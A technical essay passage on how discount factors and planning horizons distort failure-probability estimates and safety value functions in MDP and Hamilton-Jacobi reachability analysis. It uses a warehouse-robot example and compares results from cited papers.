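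In later work, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*) identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from planning over a short horizon when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, 2025) conclude that a shorter horizon may help, especially when the agent can observe only part of the system's state.

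*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, based on how much model error accumulates around it, and learns those errors from experience. In its experiments, the method learned policies much more efficiently than the alternatives. A warehouse robot using this method could plan far ahead in the well-studied corridor and only a short way ahead in the shortcut, but it would have to visit the shortcut to discover that its model is bad there.

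Poor long-range planning can result from how a planner measures progress towards its goal, not just from model error. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), planners using a learned world model reached 94% of nearby goals but only 26% of goals four times as far away. With a different measure of progress, they reached 98% at both distances. The new measure needed an accurate model, though. With another model, whose predictions drifted further from realistic states, planners using the new measure succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 70% for those using a simpler measure based on position.

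### Why rare failures are different

The 2015 experiments measured how good the chosen policy was, but a verifier needs an accurate estimate of the failure probability. A planner with γ = 0.5 may choose well and still greatly underestimate the true value, because the discounted reward it computes can't exceed 2, while the true value can be as high as 100.

The random MDPs are also unusually easy for short-horizon planners. Every action leads to one of five of the ten states, so the first choice hardly matters after a few steps, and rewards are frequent. In the example of the robot whose memory fills up after 1,000 rounds, the planner gets no such feedback. A planner that looks three rounds ahead has no reason to clear the memory until it is almost full, and if clearing takes longer than three rounds, the planner starts too late.

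Rare disasters barely change the average reward. If a policy ends in disaster in one run out of 1,000, and every reward after that is zero, the disaster lowers the average reward by at most 0.1 out of a possible 100. The average losses in the experiments were up to a few units, so a difference of 0.1 would be easy to miss.

A shorter horizon also cannot make up for a failure that is missing from the data. The largest data sets contained 500 transitions, or about 25 for each state-action pair. If an action leads to a collision 1 time in 1,000, then 25 observations of it will include no collision about 97.5% of the time. The estimated probability of that collision is then 0, whatever discount factor the planner uses. Shortening the horizon reduces the influence of estimates that vary between data sets, but this estimate is wrong in the same way in nearly all of them.

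## Can the choice of horizon or discount change which policy looks safer?

The choice of horizon or discount factor can change which of two policies has the lower failure probability, as well as the exact values. It can therefore matter even to an owner who only has to choose between the two policies.

Suppose the robot starts on the busy side of the warehouse. Under policy A, it crosses the forklift aisle in its first round, with a 2% chance of a collision, and then works in the fenced corridor, where it cannot collide. Under policy B, it stays on the busy side and collides with probability 0.0001 in every round. The unbounded failure probability is 0.02 for A and 1 for B. The discounted ones are

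p_γ(A) = 0.02γ and p_γ(B) = 0.0001γ / (1 − 0.9999γ).

| Discount factor γ | p_γ of A | p_γ of B | Horizon N | p_N of A | p_N of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.0009 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.0098 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 0.9951 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 | 203 | 0.02 | 0.0201 |
| 0.999 | 0.0200 | 0.091 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0200 | 0.50 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
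| No discount | 0.02 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.02 | 1 |

B looks safer for every γ below about 0.9951 and for every horizon up to 202 rounds. A looks safer at horizons of 203 rounds (about a day and a half of work) or longer.

Either ranking can be right, depending on how long the robot will operate. If the owner will retire it after one day, or 144 rounds, B is the better choice, with a collision risk of 1.4% instead of 2%. The discount is misleading if γ = 0.99 is chosen only to make an algorithm converge and the robot then works for a year. The algorithm selects B, which has a 99.5% chance of hitting someone within that year.

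### Putting off the failure

Now suppose the robot decides at the start of each round whether to cross the aisle or wait. Crossing now has a failure risk of 0.02. Waiting one round adds a risk of 0.0001, but with γ = 0.99 it also reduces the weighted risk of crossing by 1%, or 0.0002, so waiting looks better. The robot faces the same choice in every round, so it never crosses. Each decision to wait is correct by the chosen measure, yet the robot eventually collides with probability 1.

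In general, waiting looks better when

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.02γ < 0.02,

which holds for γ below 0.9951, the same turning point as before.

A fixed horizon creates this problem only if it moves forward as time passes. With a deadline 1,000 rounds away, the best plan is to cross at once. But a planner that always looks 200 rounds ahead rates waiting as better in every round, so it never crosses. Certifying the robot one day at a time has the same effect. B has the lowest one-day failure probability every morning, but using it for 365 days makes a collision nearly certain.

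At γ = 0.99, delaying a collision by 70 rounds offsets a doubling of its probability. In p_N, a collision delayed past step N isn't counted at all. An optimiser can therefore improve its score by postponing failures as well as by preventing them, and postponing is often easier. For example, a robot that skips its brake service avoids the risk of driving through a crowded workshop today, but is more likely to have a collision later.

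This incentive weakens as γ approaches 1. For a policy in a finite model,

p_γ ≈ p_∞ − (1 − γ) · p_∞ · E[τ | failure],

where the last factor is the average time to failure in the runs that fail. With γ close enough to 1, the delay only breaks ties between policies that are equally likely to fail, and few people would object to that.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use the counterpart of this effect to train language models. They discount the reward for a correct answer, so a model earns more by reaching it with less reasoning. For a finite set of policies, they prove that a γ close enough to 1 selects the policies with the highest probability of success and, among those, the ones that succeed soonest. A lower γ can select a faster but less reliable policy. In one version of their example, a policy that succeeds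 90% of the time in two steps scores higher than one that always succeeds in three or four, for every γ below about 0.91. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting shortened the reasoning substantially without reducing accuracy, so a suitable γ can exist in practice, but it is difficult to know in advance how high it has to be.

### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. In the warehouse, policy A is Blackwell optimal. A Blackwell optimal policy for p_γ also has the lowest possible p_∞, because p_γ tends to p_∞ as γ tends to 1.

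The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, p_γ is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as in the formula for B. The difference in p_γ between two policies is then also such a ratio, so it is zero either everywhere or at only finitely many values of γ. Only finitely many policies need to be compared, because it is enough to consider those that always choose the same action in the same state. There is therefore some value of γ below 1 beyond which the order of these policies stays the same as γ approaches 1.

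*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. For the choice between A and B, it is 0.9951. An owner who knew this value, or any value between it and 1, could use it as the discount factor in an ordinary discounted problem and get the right policy for an unlimited horizon.

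Knowing the discount factor from which a Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal is not enough, because another policy may tie with it at a higher one. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, one action has value 1 at every discount factor and is optimal from γ = 1/2 onwards. Another action has a lower value almost everywhere but reaches exactly 1 at γ = 3/4. A program that solves the problem at 3/4 might return the second action, which is not Blackwell optimal, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

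They also show that two policies can change places as often as one likes as γ rises, at any discount factors one cares to choose. Their construction uses positive and negative rewards, but failure probabilities can behave in the same way. Suppose policy X fails with probability 3% at step 1 and 8% at step 3, while policy Y fails with probability 10% at step 2. The difference between their discounted failure probabilities is

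p_γ(X) − p_γ(Y) = 0.01γ(2γ − 1)(4γ − 3).

Y looks safer below γ = 1/2, X looks safer between 1/2 and 3/4, and Y looks safer again above 3/4. Someone who tried only γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.9 would find Y safer both times and might conclude that the discount factor doesn't matter. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, credit Smallwood with showing in 1966 that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. Even if a few trial values give the same optimal policy, the optimal policy may still change at higher discount factors.

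### How close to 1 is close enough?

Grand-Clément and Petrik give an upper limit for the Blackwell discount factor that needs no assumption about how the states connect. It does require every transition probability and reward to be a fraction with the same denominator m. Let |S| be the number of states and r the largest numerator of any reward, ignoring its sign. Then the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

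η = 1 / (2 · K^(K/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^K), with K = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2|S| · r · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|.

The formula comes from number theory. Wherever two policies cross, γ and 1 are both roots of the same polynomial of degree K. Multiplying this polynomial by a power of m makes its coefficients whole numbers whose absolute values add up to at most L. Any two different roots of such a polynomial are at least η apart.

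The warehouse example has three states (busy side, fenced corridor and collided) and m = 10,000. If the reward in each round is minus the probability of a collision in that round, then r = 200. The formula gives η ≈ 10^−148, whereas the true turning point is 0.0049 below 1, so the bound is correct but too loose to help choose γ.

In *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) improved the bound by measuring how close a root can come to 1 instead of how close any two roots can be to each other. For the same example, their formula puts the bound about 5 × 10^−26 below 1, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 2 × 10^25 rounds. They acknowledge that their bounds are still very close to 1.

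Better proofs can tighten these limits only so far. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens them further, but it also reports earlier constructions with n states in which the effective horizon at the Blackwell discount factor is of order 2^(n/3). That is around a million steps for 60 states and around 10^30 for 300.

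Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming can solve the discounted problem in polynomial time even when γ is at their limit, because the number of digits in η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This assumes that the model is exact.

The common denominator is essential, and the warehouse example shows why. If B's collision probability is q per round instead of 0.0001, the turning point lies at

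1 − γ = 49q / (1 − q).

When q is one in a billion, the effective horizon at the turning point is about 20 million rounds, or nearly 400 years. As q shrinks, the turning point moves towards 1, so no formula based only on the number of states can give an upper bound below 1 for it. At q = 0 there is no turning point, and B is safer at every discount factor.

Allamigeon and colleagues note that a common denominator arises naturally when someone estimates the probabilities as observed frequencies. But then m depends on the number of observations, and the resulting bound applies to the estimated model. If the records contain no collision on the busy side, the estimated q is 0 and the Blackwell optimal policy in the model is B. A very high γ does not prevent this, because the model contains no late failures.

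### Allowing for model error in the choice

Robust MDPs account for model error by using a set of plausible transition models. The owner specifies the set and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result, as if an adversary chose the model after seeing the policy. The set is "sa-rectangular" if the adversary can choose the next-state distribution separately for each state and action. It is "s-rectangular" if the adversary can choose separately for each state, but the distributions for different actions in that state may be linked.

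In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) found that some robust MDPs have no Blackwell optimal policy, even with finitely many states and actions. In their simplest counterexample, which is s-rectangular, the decision-maker randomizes between two actions, and the adversary picks a number that makes one action better in the long run and the other worse. At discount factor γ, the best probability of choosing the first action is 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 0.495 at γ = 0.99 and 0.4995 at γ = 0.999. Each γ above 1/2 has exactly one best policy, and that policy keeps changing as γ approaches 1.

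The sa-rectangular counterexample is harder to build. It starts from a single action, which we can describe as a failure problem. In each round, the robot leaves its current state with probability α, which the adversary chooses, and the adversary can turn up to α(1 − α) of that probability into a collision. The robot then eventually collides with probability up to 1 − α. This limit rises as α shrinks, but at α = 0 the robot stays where it is and never collides. Discounting gives later collisions less weight, so the worst α is about 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. Grand-Clément and colleagues then add a second action with a slightly different set of possible models. The boundaries of the two sets cross infinitely often near α = 0. As γ rises, the worst case moves along these boundaries, and the better action changes at each crossing.

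Two results limit how much these examples matter for safety verification. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for any closed sa-rectangular set, a single policy stays within every chosen margin ε of the best worst case once γ is close enough to 1. The margin applies to the value multiplied by 1 − γ, and p_γ is such a quantity. They also prove that a Blackwell optimal policy exists if the sa-rectangular set can be described using polynomials and exponentials. This condition rules out infinite oscillation and covers virtually every sa-rectangular set in practical use, including the set of all models within a total variation distance δ of an estimate. However, nobody has a practical way to find the required γ. The known bound for sets with flat sides, such as the total variation set, is too close to 1 to use even in very simple cases.

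In the warehouse, let δ = 0.0001. In A's worst case the corridor leaks with probability 0.0001 per round, and in B's worst case the collision rate doubles to 0.0002. Both policies then have a worst-case p_∞ of 1, so the unbounded measure cannot separate them. The worst-case p_γ can, and it favours A for every γ above about 0.9952, because A's worst case takes about 9,800 rounds on average to end in a collision and B's takes 5,000. The choice under the robust Blackwell criterion is therefore still sensible here, but it now depends on how soon the robot will hit someone rather than whether it will.

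### Long horizons of unknown length

Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, compare policies without a discount factor. Their decision-maker knows that the process will last a long time but not how long. For a safety problem, one policy *overtakes* another if its p_N is strictly smaller for every N from some point on. A overtakes B because its p_N is strictly smaller for every N from 203 on. A policy is overtaking optimal if no other policy overtakes it.

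A policy with a lower p_∞ always overtakes one with a higher p_∞, so the new criterion makes a difference only between policies that tie in the long run. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues give an example about reaching a target that shows how it can disagree with discounting in such cases. Strategy *a* reaches the target with probability 0.11 in every step. Strategy *b* reaches it with probability 0.5 in the first step and 0.1 in each later one. Both eventually succeed with probability 1. Up to step 52, *b* is more likely to have reached the target, but from step 53 onwards *a* is more likely to have done so, so *a* overtakes *b*. Yet if the decision-maker receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the target, *b* has the higher discounted value for every γ. It also reaches the target sooner on average, after 6 steps instead of 9.1.

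If the target is a collision, the preferences reverse, so *b* is safer over all long horizons and discounting favors *a*. Raising γ doesn't change this, because *a* is also Blackwell optimal. But the discounted choice hardly seems like a mistake here. By step 53 only about 0.2% of runs have avoided a collision under either strategy, and *b* gains its tiny advantage among them by accepting a 50% chance of a collision in the first step. Most owners would choose *a*. The overtaking criterion gives no weight to any finite number of early steps, which is reasonable only for someone sure that early steps don't matter.

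An overtaking optimal policy does not always exist. The safety version of the counterexample again involves postponing risk. In each step, the robot can take a 50% risk of failure and face the same choice again. Alternatively, it can take no risk now and a 75% risk in the next step, followed by 50% in every step after that. Two 50% risks in a row also give a 75% chance of failure, so the second option is safer only at a horizon that falls between the risk-free step and the 75% risk. A policy that randomises in every step has some chance of having just taken the risk-free step, whatever the horizon, so it overtakes every policy that does not randomise. But another policy can overtake it by shifting a little of that chance to later steps, and that policy can be overtaken in the same way, without end.

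Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also prove some positive results, which carry over from reaching a target to avoiding one.

- If each action can lead to at most one state other than failure, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state holds its own against all non-random policies. None of them overtakes it, even in a weaker sense that allows ties at some horizons.
- If, from every starting state, some policy overtakes all others in that weaker sense, then a single policy that depends only on the current state is overtaking optimal from everywhere.
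- If the transition probabilities are "generic", as though someone had drawn them at random with every transition possible, then one non-random policy overtakes all others that depend only on the current state.

In the generic case, such as a learned model with a softmax layer, every policy eventually fails. A policy's chance of surviving N steps shrinks roughly like λ^N, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions between safe states, so the policy with the largest λ looks safest over long horizons. In the warehouse, this long-run ranking depends on whether the modelled leak in the corridor or the modelled collision rate on the busy side is smaller. If the model has 0.0001 for the corridor and 0.00005 for the busy side, B eventually looks safer than A, although each number is within 0.0001 of the truth.

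### The ranking under model error

A discount factor above 0.9951 puts A and B in their long-run order. But at 0.9951, a per-step model error of δ = 0.0001 allows an error of about 0.02 in each discounted failure probability, which is as large as the risks themselves. The next table shows what the true values could be, given the model described at the start and δ = 0.0001.

| Discount factor γ | True p_γ of A | True p_γ of B | Conclusion |
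|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.018 to 0.019 | 0 to 0.002 | B is safer |
| 0.99 | 0.0197 to 0.029 | 0 to 0.0194 | B is safer |
| 0.9951 | 0.020 to 0.039 | 0 to 0.039 | Undecided |
| 0.999 | 0.020 to 0.109 | 0 to 0.167 | Undecided |
| No discount | 0.020 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Undecided |

With this model, the owner can be sure that B is safer by a measure that gives most weight to the near future. The owner cannot be sure that A is safer in the long run with any discount factor, because B's collision rate in the model is no larger than the model's error, so its true rate might be zero. The conclusion most robust to model error therefore favors B, even though in the model B is almost certain to hit someone within the year.

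A better model can resolve this. With δ = 0.00001 and γ = 0.999, A's failure probability is at most 0.030 and B's is at least 0.082, so A is certainly safer. Even with the best choice of γ, showing that A is safer requires a δ below about 0.00005, or half of B's collision rate. Estimating B's rate that closely with 95% confidence by counting collisions takes about 150,000 rounds on the busy side. One robot would need nearly three years and would have about 15 collisions.

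The owner needs much less data if an inspection can establish that the fence has no gap. A's unbounded failure probability is then between 0.0199 and 0.0201, with no discount factor. B's is 1 if its collision rate is above zero and 0 otherwise. If that rate is the same in every round, a single recorded collision on the busy side shows that A is safer in the long run.

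## Does discounting change the answer when safety is a yes-or-no question?

If an owner only needs to know whether failure is possible at all, discounting doesn't change the answer for a Markov chain, because p_γ is 0 exactly when p_∞ is 0. By definition, p_γ is the sum of γ^k · Pr(τ = k) over all k. Every γ^k is positive, so the sum is 0 only if every Pr(τ = k) is 0, which is also when p_∞ is 0.

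A fixed horizon also gives the right answer if it is long enough. In a chain with |S| states, the shortest route to an unsafe state visits no state twice, so it takes at most |S| − 1 steps. If p_N is 0 for N = |S| − 1, then p_∞ is 0 too. The robot whose memory fills up needs a horizon of this full length. Its log can hold from 0 to 1,000 entries, which makes 1,001 working states, and *collided* is the 1,002nd, so |S| − 1 is 1,001. The robot crashes in round 1,001, and any shorter horizon would miss the crash.

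Searching the graph of possible transitions is a safer way to get the answer than computing p_γ and checking whether it looks like zero. For that same robot with γ = 0.99, p_γ is 0.99^1001, or about 0.00004, so a program that rounds to three decimal places would print 0 even though the robot is certain to collide.

None of this helps if the model assigns probability zero to something that can happen, as when it omits the gap in the corridor's fence. If the gap causes a collision with probability one in a billion per round, then with γ = 0.99 the true p_γ is about one in ten million and the modelled one is 0. The error in p_γ is tiny, but the model still gives the wrong answer to whether the robot can ever collide.

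### The worst future margin

Robotics engineers often ask the yes-or-no question about systems that move through a continuous space, either deterministically or with limited disturbances. They describe safety with a margin ℓ(x), which is positive when the state x is unsafe. Suppose the warehouse has a painted line around a workbench that the robot must not cross, and ℓ is how far the robot is over the line, in metres. Then ℓ = −1 when the robot is one metre short of the line, and ℓ = 0.1 when it is ten centimetres over.

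For a fixed policy, the Hamilton-Jacobi safety value V(x) is the worst (largest) margin from state x onward. If V(x) is positive, the robot will cross the line at some point, and otherwise it never will. The name comes from the partial differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time. When the policy is not fixed, the controller minimizes V, and in many versions an adversarial disturbance maximizes it.

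The worst margin from now on is either the current one or the worst one from the next state x′ onwards, so

V(x) = max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}.

The standard method solves this on a grid covering the whole state space, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* puts the practical limit at about five variables. Reinforcement learning can handle many more, but its convergence proofs usually need a contraction, and this equation doesn't define one. If ℓ never exceeds 1, for example, V = 5 everywhere satisfies the equation, even though it would mean that every state leads to failure.

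Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) make the same point about the mirror-image equation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. They add that a contraction is useful in practice when new data change the model slightly, because the old solution is a good starting guess for the new one and iterating a contraction from that guess is guaranteed to converge.

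### A discount that can change the sign

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used a discount factor to obtain a contraction, and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. With positive ℓ unsafe, their equation is

V(x) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(x) + γ · max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}.

Here γ acts as the probability that the run continues, as in the random shutdown described earlier. If the run ends now, only the current margin counts.

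Suppose the robot is one metre short of the line now and will be ten centimetres over it from the next step onwards. The next state has V = 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the current state has

V = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.01.

This value is negative even though the true worst margin is 0.1, so anyone who relies on its sign will classify a robot one step from a violation as safe.

The discounted failure probability can't make this mistake because a safe step adds 0 to it, so nothing can cancel a later failure. Fisac and colleagues' equation averages later margins with the current one, so a large safety margin now can outweigh a small violation later. If the robot stays one metre short of the limit for k steps and then goes ten centimetres past it, the equation gives V = −1 + 1.1γ^k. V is positive, and so warns of the violation, only while γ^k is above 0.909. At γ = 0.99, the warning comes at most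 9 steps ahead, although the effective horizon is 100 steps. A violation of a full metre would be detected 68 steps ahead.

In practice, people raise γ towards 1 during training, and V tends to the true value in that limit. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) still build on this equation in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, and they add the condition γ → 1 when they use the sign of V to define a policy's safe set. Their policies did well in 11 simulated environments, with an average safety cost of at most 0.03 per run over 1,500 test runs in each. These results are good evidence about how the policies behave, but they don't test whether the sign of V is right at any particular γ.

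Their version also allows random transitions and uses the expected value of V at the next state, which creates a second way to miss a failure. If the next state has V = −1 with probability 99% and V = 0.1 with probability 1%, the average is −0.989 and the 1% disappears. (They use the opposite sign convention, but the arithmetic is the same.)

### Is the method conservative?

Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the earlier method as learning a "conservative approximation to the viability kernel", which is the set of states from which a controller can keep the system safe forever. A conservative approximation may leave out some safe states but never includes an unsafe one. However, the one-step example shows that the equation can include an unsafe state.

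Its errors all go in that direction. If the value at the next state is no larger than the true worst margin there, then ℓ(x) and max{ℓ(x), V(x′)} are both no larger than the true worst margin at x, so their weighted average is no larger either. If we start from a very low guess and apply the equation repeatedly, every guess stays at or below the true worst margin, and so does the solution. A positive V therefore proves that the robot will cross the line, but when V is negative the robot may or may not cross it.

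The claim also fails under the sign convention of Rao and colleagues, who count negative margins as unsafe and replace the maximum with a minimum. The example then gives +0.01, which is again safe.

The claim is true of the related reach-avoid problem, in which the robot must reach a target without failing on the way. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* discounts this problem in a similar way and proves that, for every γ below 1, the robot can succeed from any state with a successful score. The paper notes that this is "unlike the previously derived safety-only analog".

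If the run ends early, a robot that only has to avoid the line has succeeded if it is still behind the line, but a robot that has to reach its charger has failed unless it is already there. The possibility of an early end therefore makes avoiding the line look easier and reaching the charger look harder. Suppose the robot is one metre from the charger, will be ten centimetres inside the charging bay from the next step onwards, and is in no danger. With γ = 0.9, its reach-avoid value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.01. Positive values mean failure, so the equation classifies the robot as failing even though it is one step from success.

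This guarantee holds for the exact solution of the equation. The paper's neural networks had false-success rates of 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars and 20% for a lunar lander. For the cars, simulating the learned policy from each state instead of relying on its predicted value reduced the rate to zero. This works as long as the simulator is accurate. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches the target. Guaranteeing safety indefinitely requires a target set that the system can stay in for ever.

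### Discounting without changing the sign

A discount leaves the sign alone if it multiplies each margin by a positive number instead of averaging margins together. We can define V(x) as the largest value of γ^k · ℓ(x_k) over all future steps k, where x_k is the state after k steps. It satisfies

V(x) = max{ℓ(x), γ · V(x′)}.

Changing V(x′) by d changes the right-hand side by at most γd, so this equation is a contraction too. In the example, V is now max{−1, 0.9 × 0.1} = 0.09, which correctly indicates a violation.

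In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) work this out in continuous time, where a margin t time units ahead has weight e^(−λt) for a discount rate λ. They credit Choi and colleagues with a discounted value function that has the right sign. Reinforcement learning also needed a contractive equation whose only solution is that function, which they supply. They write out the proofs for reaching a target and treat avoiding one as analogous.

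Over an unlimited future, discounting preserves little more than the sign of the safety margin. If the robot stays one metre short of the line for ever, its discounted margin −γ^k rises towards 0, so V is 0. V is also 0 if the robot stays one centimetre short, so an owner can no longer tell a comfortable margin from a narrow one. Li and colleagues prove the same for their own discounted value function, which also keeps the sign. Every state from which the system can stay safe for ever has a value of exactly 0, and every other state has a value on the unsafe side of 0.

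*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) gets the same pattern by adding up discounted costs. The cost is negative inside the target and zero elsewhere, so the total is negative if the system can reach the target and zero if it can't. Apart from the sign, this total is the discounted cost sum D_γ from earlier, which is also zero exactly when failure is impossible.

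### The dispute over the 2018 version

In 2018, Akametalu and colleagues considered multiplying the margin by e^(−λt) but decided against it. Their margin is the distance to the unsafe set, which is positive outside the set, and they look for its smallest value over time. Multiplying a positive distance by e^(−λt) shrinks it more at later times, so later moments become more likely to supply the minimum, whereas discounting is supposed to make them count for less.

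Their solution was to subtract the largest possible distance L before discounting, so that no number is positive, and to add it back at the end:

Z = L + min over t of e^(−λt) · (distance at time t − L).

This gives a contraction, but it moves the boundary between safe and unsafe. In the painted-line example, with L = 1 and a weight of 0.9 after one step, Z = 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1 − 1) = 0.01. Positive values count as safe here, so this is the same mistake as before, and the same size.

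El-Hajj and colleagues object that this value function only approximates the original reachability problem. Solanki and colleagues say that it matches the true reachable set only as the discount rate goes to zero. Both objections are right, but Akametalu and colleagues had already said as much. They state that no particular level of Z marks the edge of the unsafe region, and that the states with Z ≤ 0 are only part of it. To be sure of including every state that leads to failure, they raise the threshold from 0 to

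L · (1 − e^(−λT)),

where T is an upper limit on how long the system takes to reach its closest point to the unsafe set. With T equal to one step, the threshold in the example is 0.1, and the state with Z = 0.01 is correctly flagged. With no limit on T, the threshold rises to L and every state gets flagged. So this method can only give a cautious answer to someone who already has a time limit.

The disagreement is about what a discount should preserve. Akametalu and colleagues wanted late margins to have less influence on the value. El-Hajj and colleagues need only the sign to be right, so it doesn't matter to them if the minimum comes from a late moment in a safe run.

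### Late failures and small numbers

Discounting keeps the sign, but it can make late failures hard to detect when V has to be approximated. A violation of size b that comes k steps from now contributes only γ^k · b. El-Hajj and colleagues show that if no margin is larger than M in size, ignoring everything more than t time units ahead changes the value by at most M · e^(−λt). They use this bound to prove continuity, but it also means that a neural network with a larger error can miss every failure after that time, however many there are.

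The table shows how many steps ahead a ten-centimetre violation can be and still guarantee a positive value, if the robot stays one metre short of the line until then.

| Discount factor γ | Fisac and colleagues' equation, solved exactly | Sign-keeping equation, solved exactly | Sign-keeping equation, error up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | any number | 21 |
| 0.99 | 9 | any number | 229 |
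| 0.999 | 95 | any number | 2,301 |
| 0.9999 | 953 | any number | 23,024 |

The sign-keeping equation is clearly better here, even with the error, but the owner can't fix the remaining problem by being more cautious. To be sure of catching every failure despite an error of 0.01, the owner would have to treat any learned value above −0.01 as unsafe. That would also mean rejecting states that are safe forever, because their true value is 0.

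The last column also makes large values of γ look better than they are, because it holds the error fixed. In practice, a learning algorithm can check only how closely its solution satisfies the equation at each state. Akametalu and colleagues cite a standard result that, if the two sides of the equation differ by at most e everywhere, the solution can be off by as much as e/(1 − γ). If e is 0.0001, the error in V is at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, as in the table. At γ = 0.999 it could be 0.1, which is enough to hide a ten-centimetre violation completely. The longest warning this bound can guarantee is only about 367 steps, at γ ≈ 0.9973. In general, it is roughly b/(2.7e) steps. A small error per step again limits how far ahead a warning can be guaranteed, but here the error comes from the learning algorithm, not the transition model.

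One way to avoid this problem is to judge safety by simulation rather than by the size of the value. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a backup policy with a value of β^N if it safely reaches a certified region in N steps and 0 if it doesn't, where β is the discount factor. The value shrinks as N grows, but they use it only for training. To decide whether an action is safe, they simulate the backup policy and check that it still reaches the certified region in time. Simulated vehicles using this method stayed safe in all 10,000 test runs of a lane-keeping task and all 10,000 of a quadrotor task. The method needs a known deterministic model of the system, or a simulator that can stand in for one.

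### λ-Reachability

In Fisac and colleagues' equation, γ has to be below 1 for learning to converge and close to 1 for the answer to be right. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate parameter for each of these requirements. Its λ is a probability and is unrelated to the discount rate above.

To update the value of a state, their method draws a random number of steps n, with mean 1/(1 − λ), and takes the worst margin actually observed over those n steps of a recorded run. Then, with probability s^n for some constant s below 1, it also looks up the current estimate of V at the state reached after n steps and uses that if it is worse. Otherwise it ignores what comes later. (Chen and colleagues write δ for s.)

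Two guesses at V can affect the result only through that last lookup, so the update shrinks the difference between them by a factor of at least the average of s^n, which is

(1 − λ)s / (1 − λs).

With λ and s both at 0.99, the contraction factor is about 0.50, so each update shrinks the difference by at least about half. The older equation with γ = 0.99 guarantees a reduction of only 1% per update. As λ approaches 1 with s fixed, the solution approaches the true worst margin and the contraction becomes stronger.

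For λ below 1, the solution still errs towards "safe", and Chen and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the true value. In the painted-line example, solving their equation exactly with both parameters at 0.99 gives a warning up to 49 steps ahead, compared with 9 for the older equation at γ = 0.99. The two jobs are not fully separate until λ reaches its limit. For example, lowering s to 0.5 cuts the warning to 10 steps.

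Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They first trained a walking policy, then learned its safety value from simulated runs that each began with a disturbance to the robot. The tasks were to keep its balance on flat or rough ground and to avoid incoming balls. In tests on a real robot, they pushed it and threw balls at it.

In the next table, "warning" is the average share of the time before a failure during which the value was already positive. "Missed" is the share of states that led to failure but had a safe value. The older method is Fisac and colleagues' equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training.

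| Task | λ-Reachability: warning | Missed | Older method: warning | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 99.98% | 0.2% | 22% | 49% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 98% | 6.5% | 22% | 60% |
| Balls, simulated | 99% | 6.1% | 23% | 60% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 81% | 20% | 62% | 45% |
| Balls, real robot | 74% | 31% | 14% | 72% |

This is a large improvement, but the discount probably explains only part of it. With λ = 0, the new method uses only one step of lookahead, like the older one, but doesn't average in the current margin, and it still missed 47% of the dangerous states on flat ground in simulation. Chen and colleagues attribute the older method's poor results mainly to slow learning, because information about a failure spreads back only one step per update. In their tests of s on flat ground in simulation, lowering s from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the share of missed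 states from 0.2% to 17.5%, which agrees with the calculation above.

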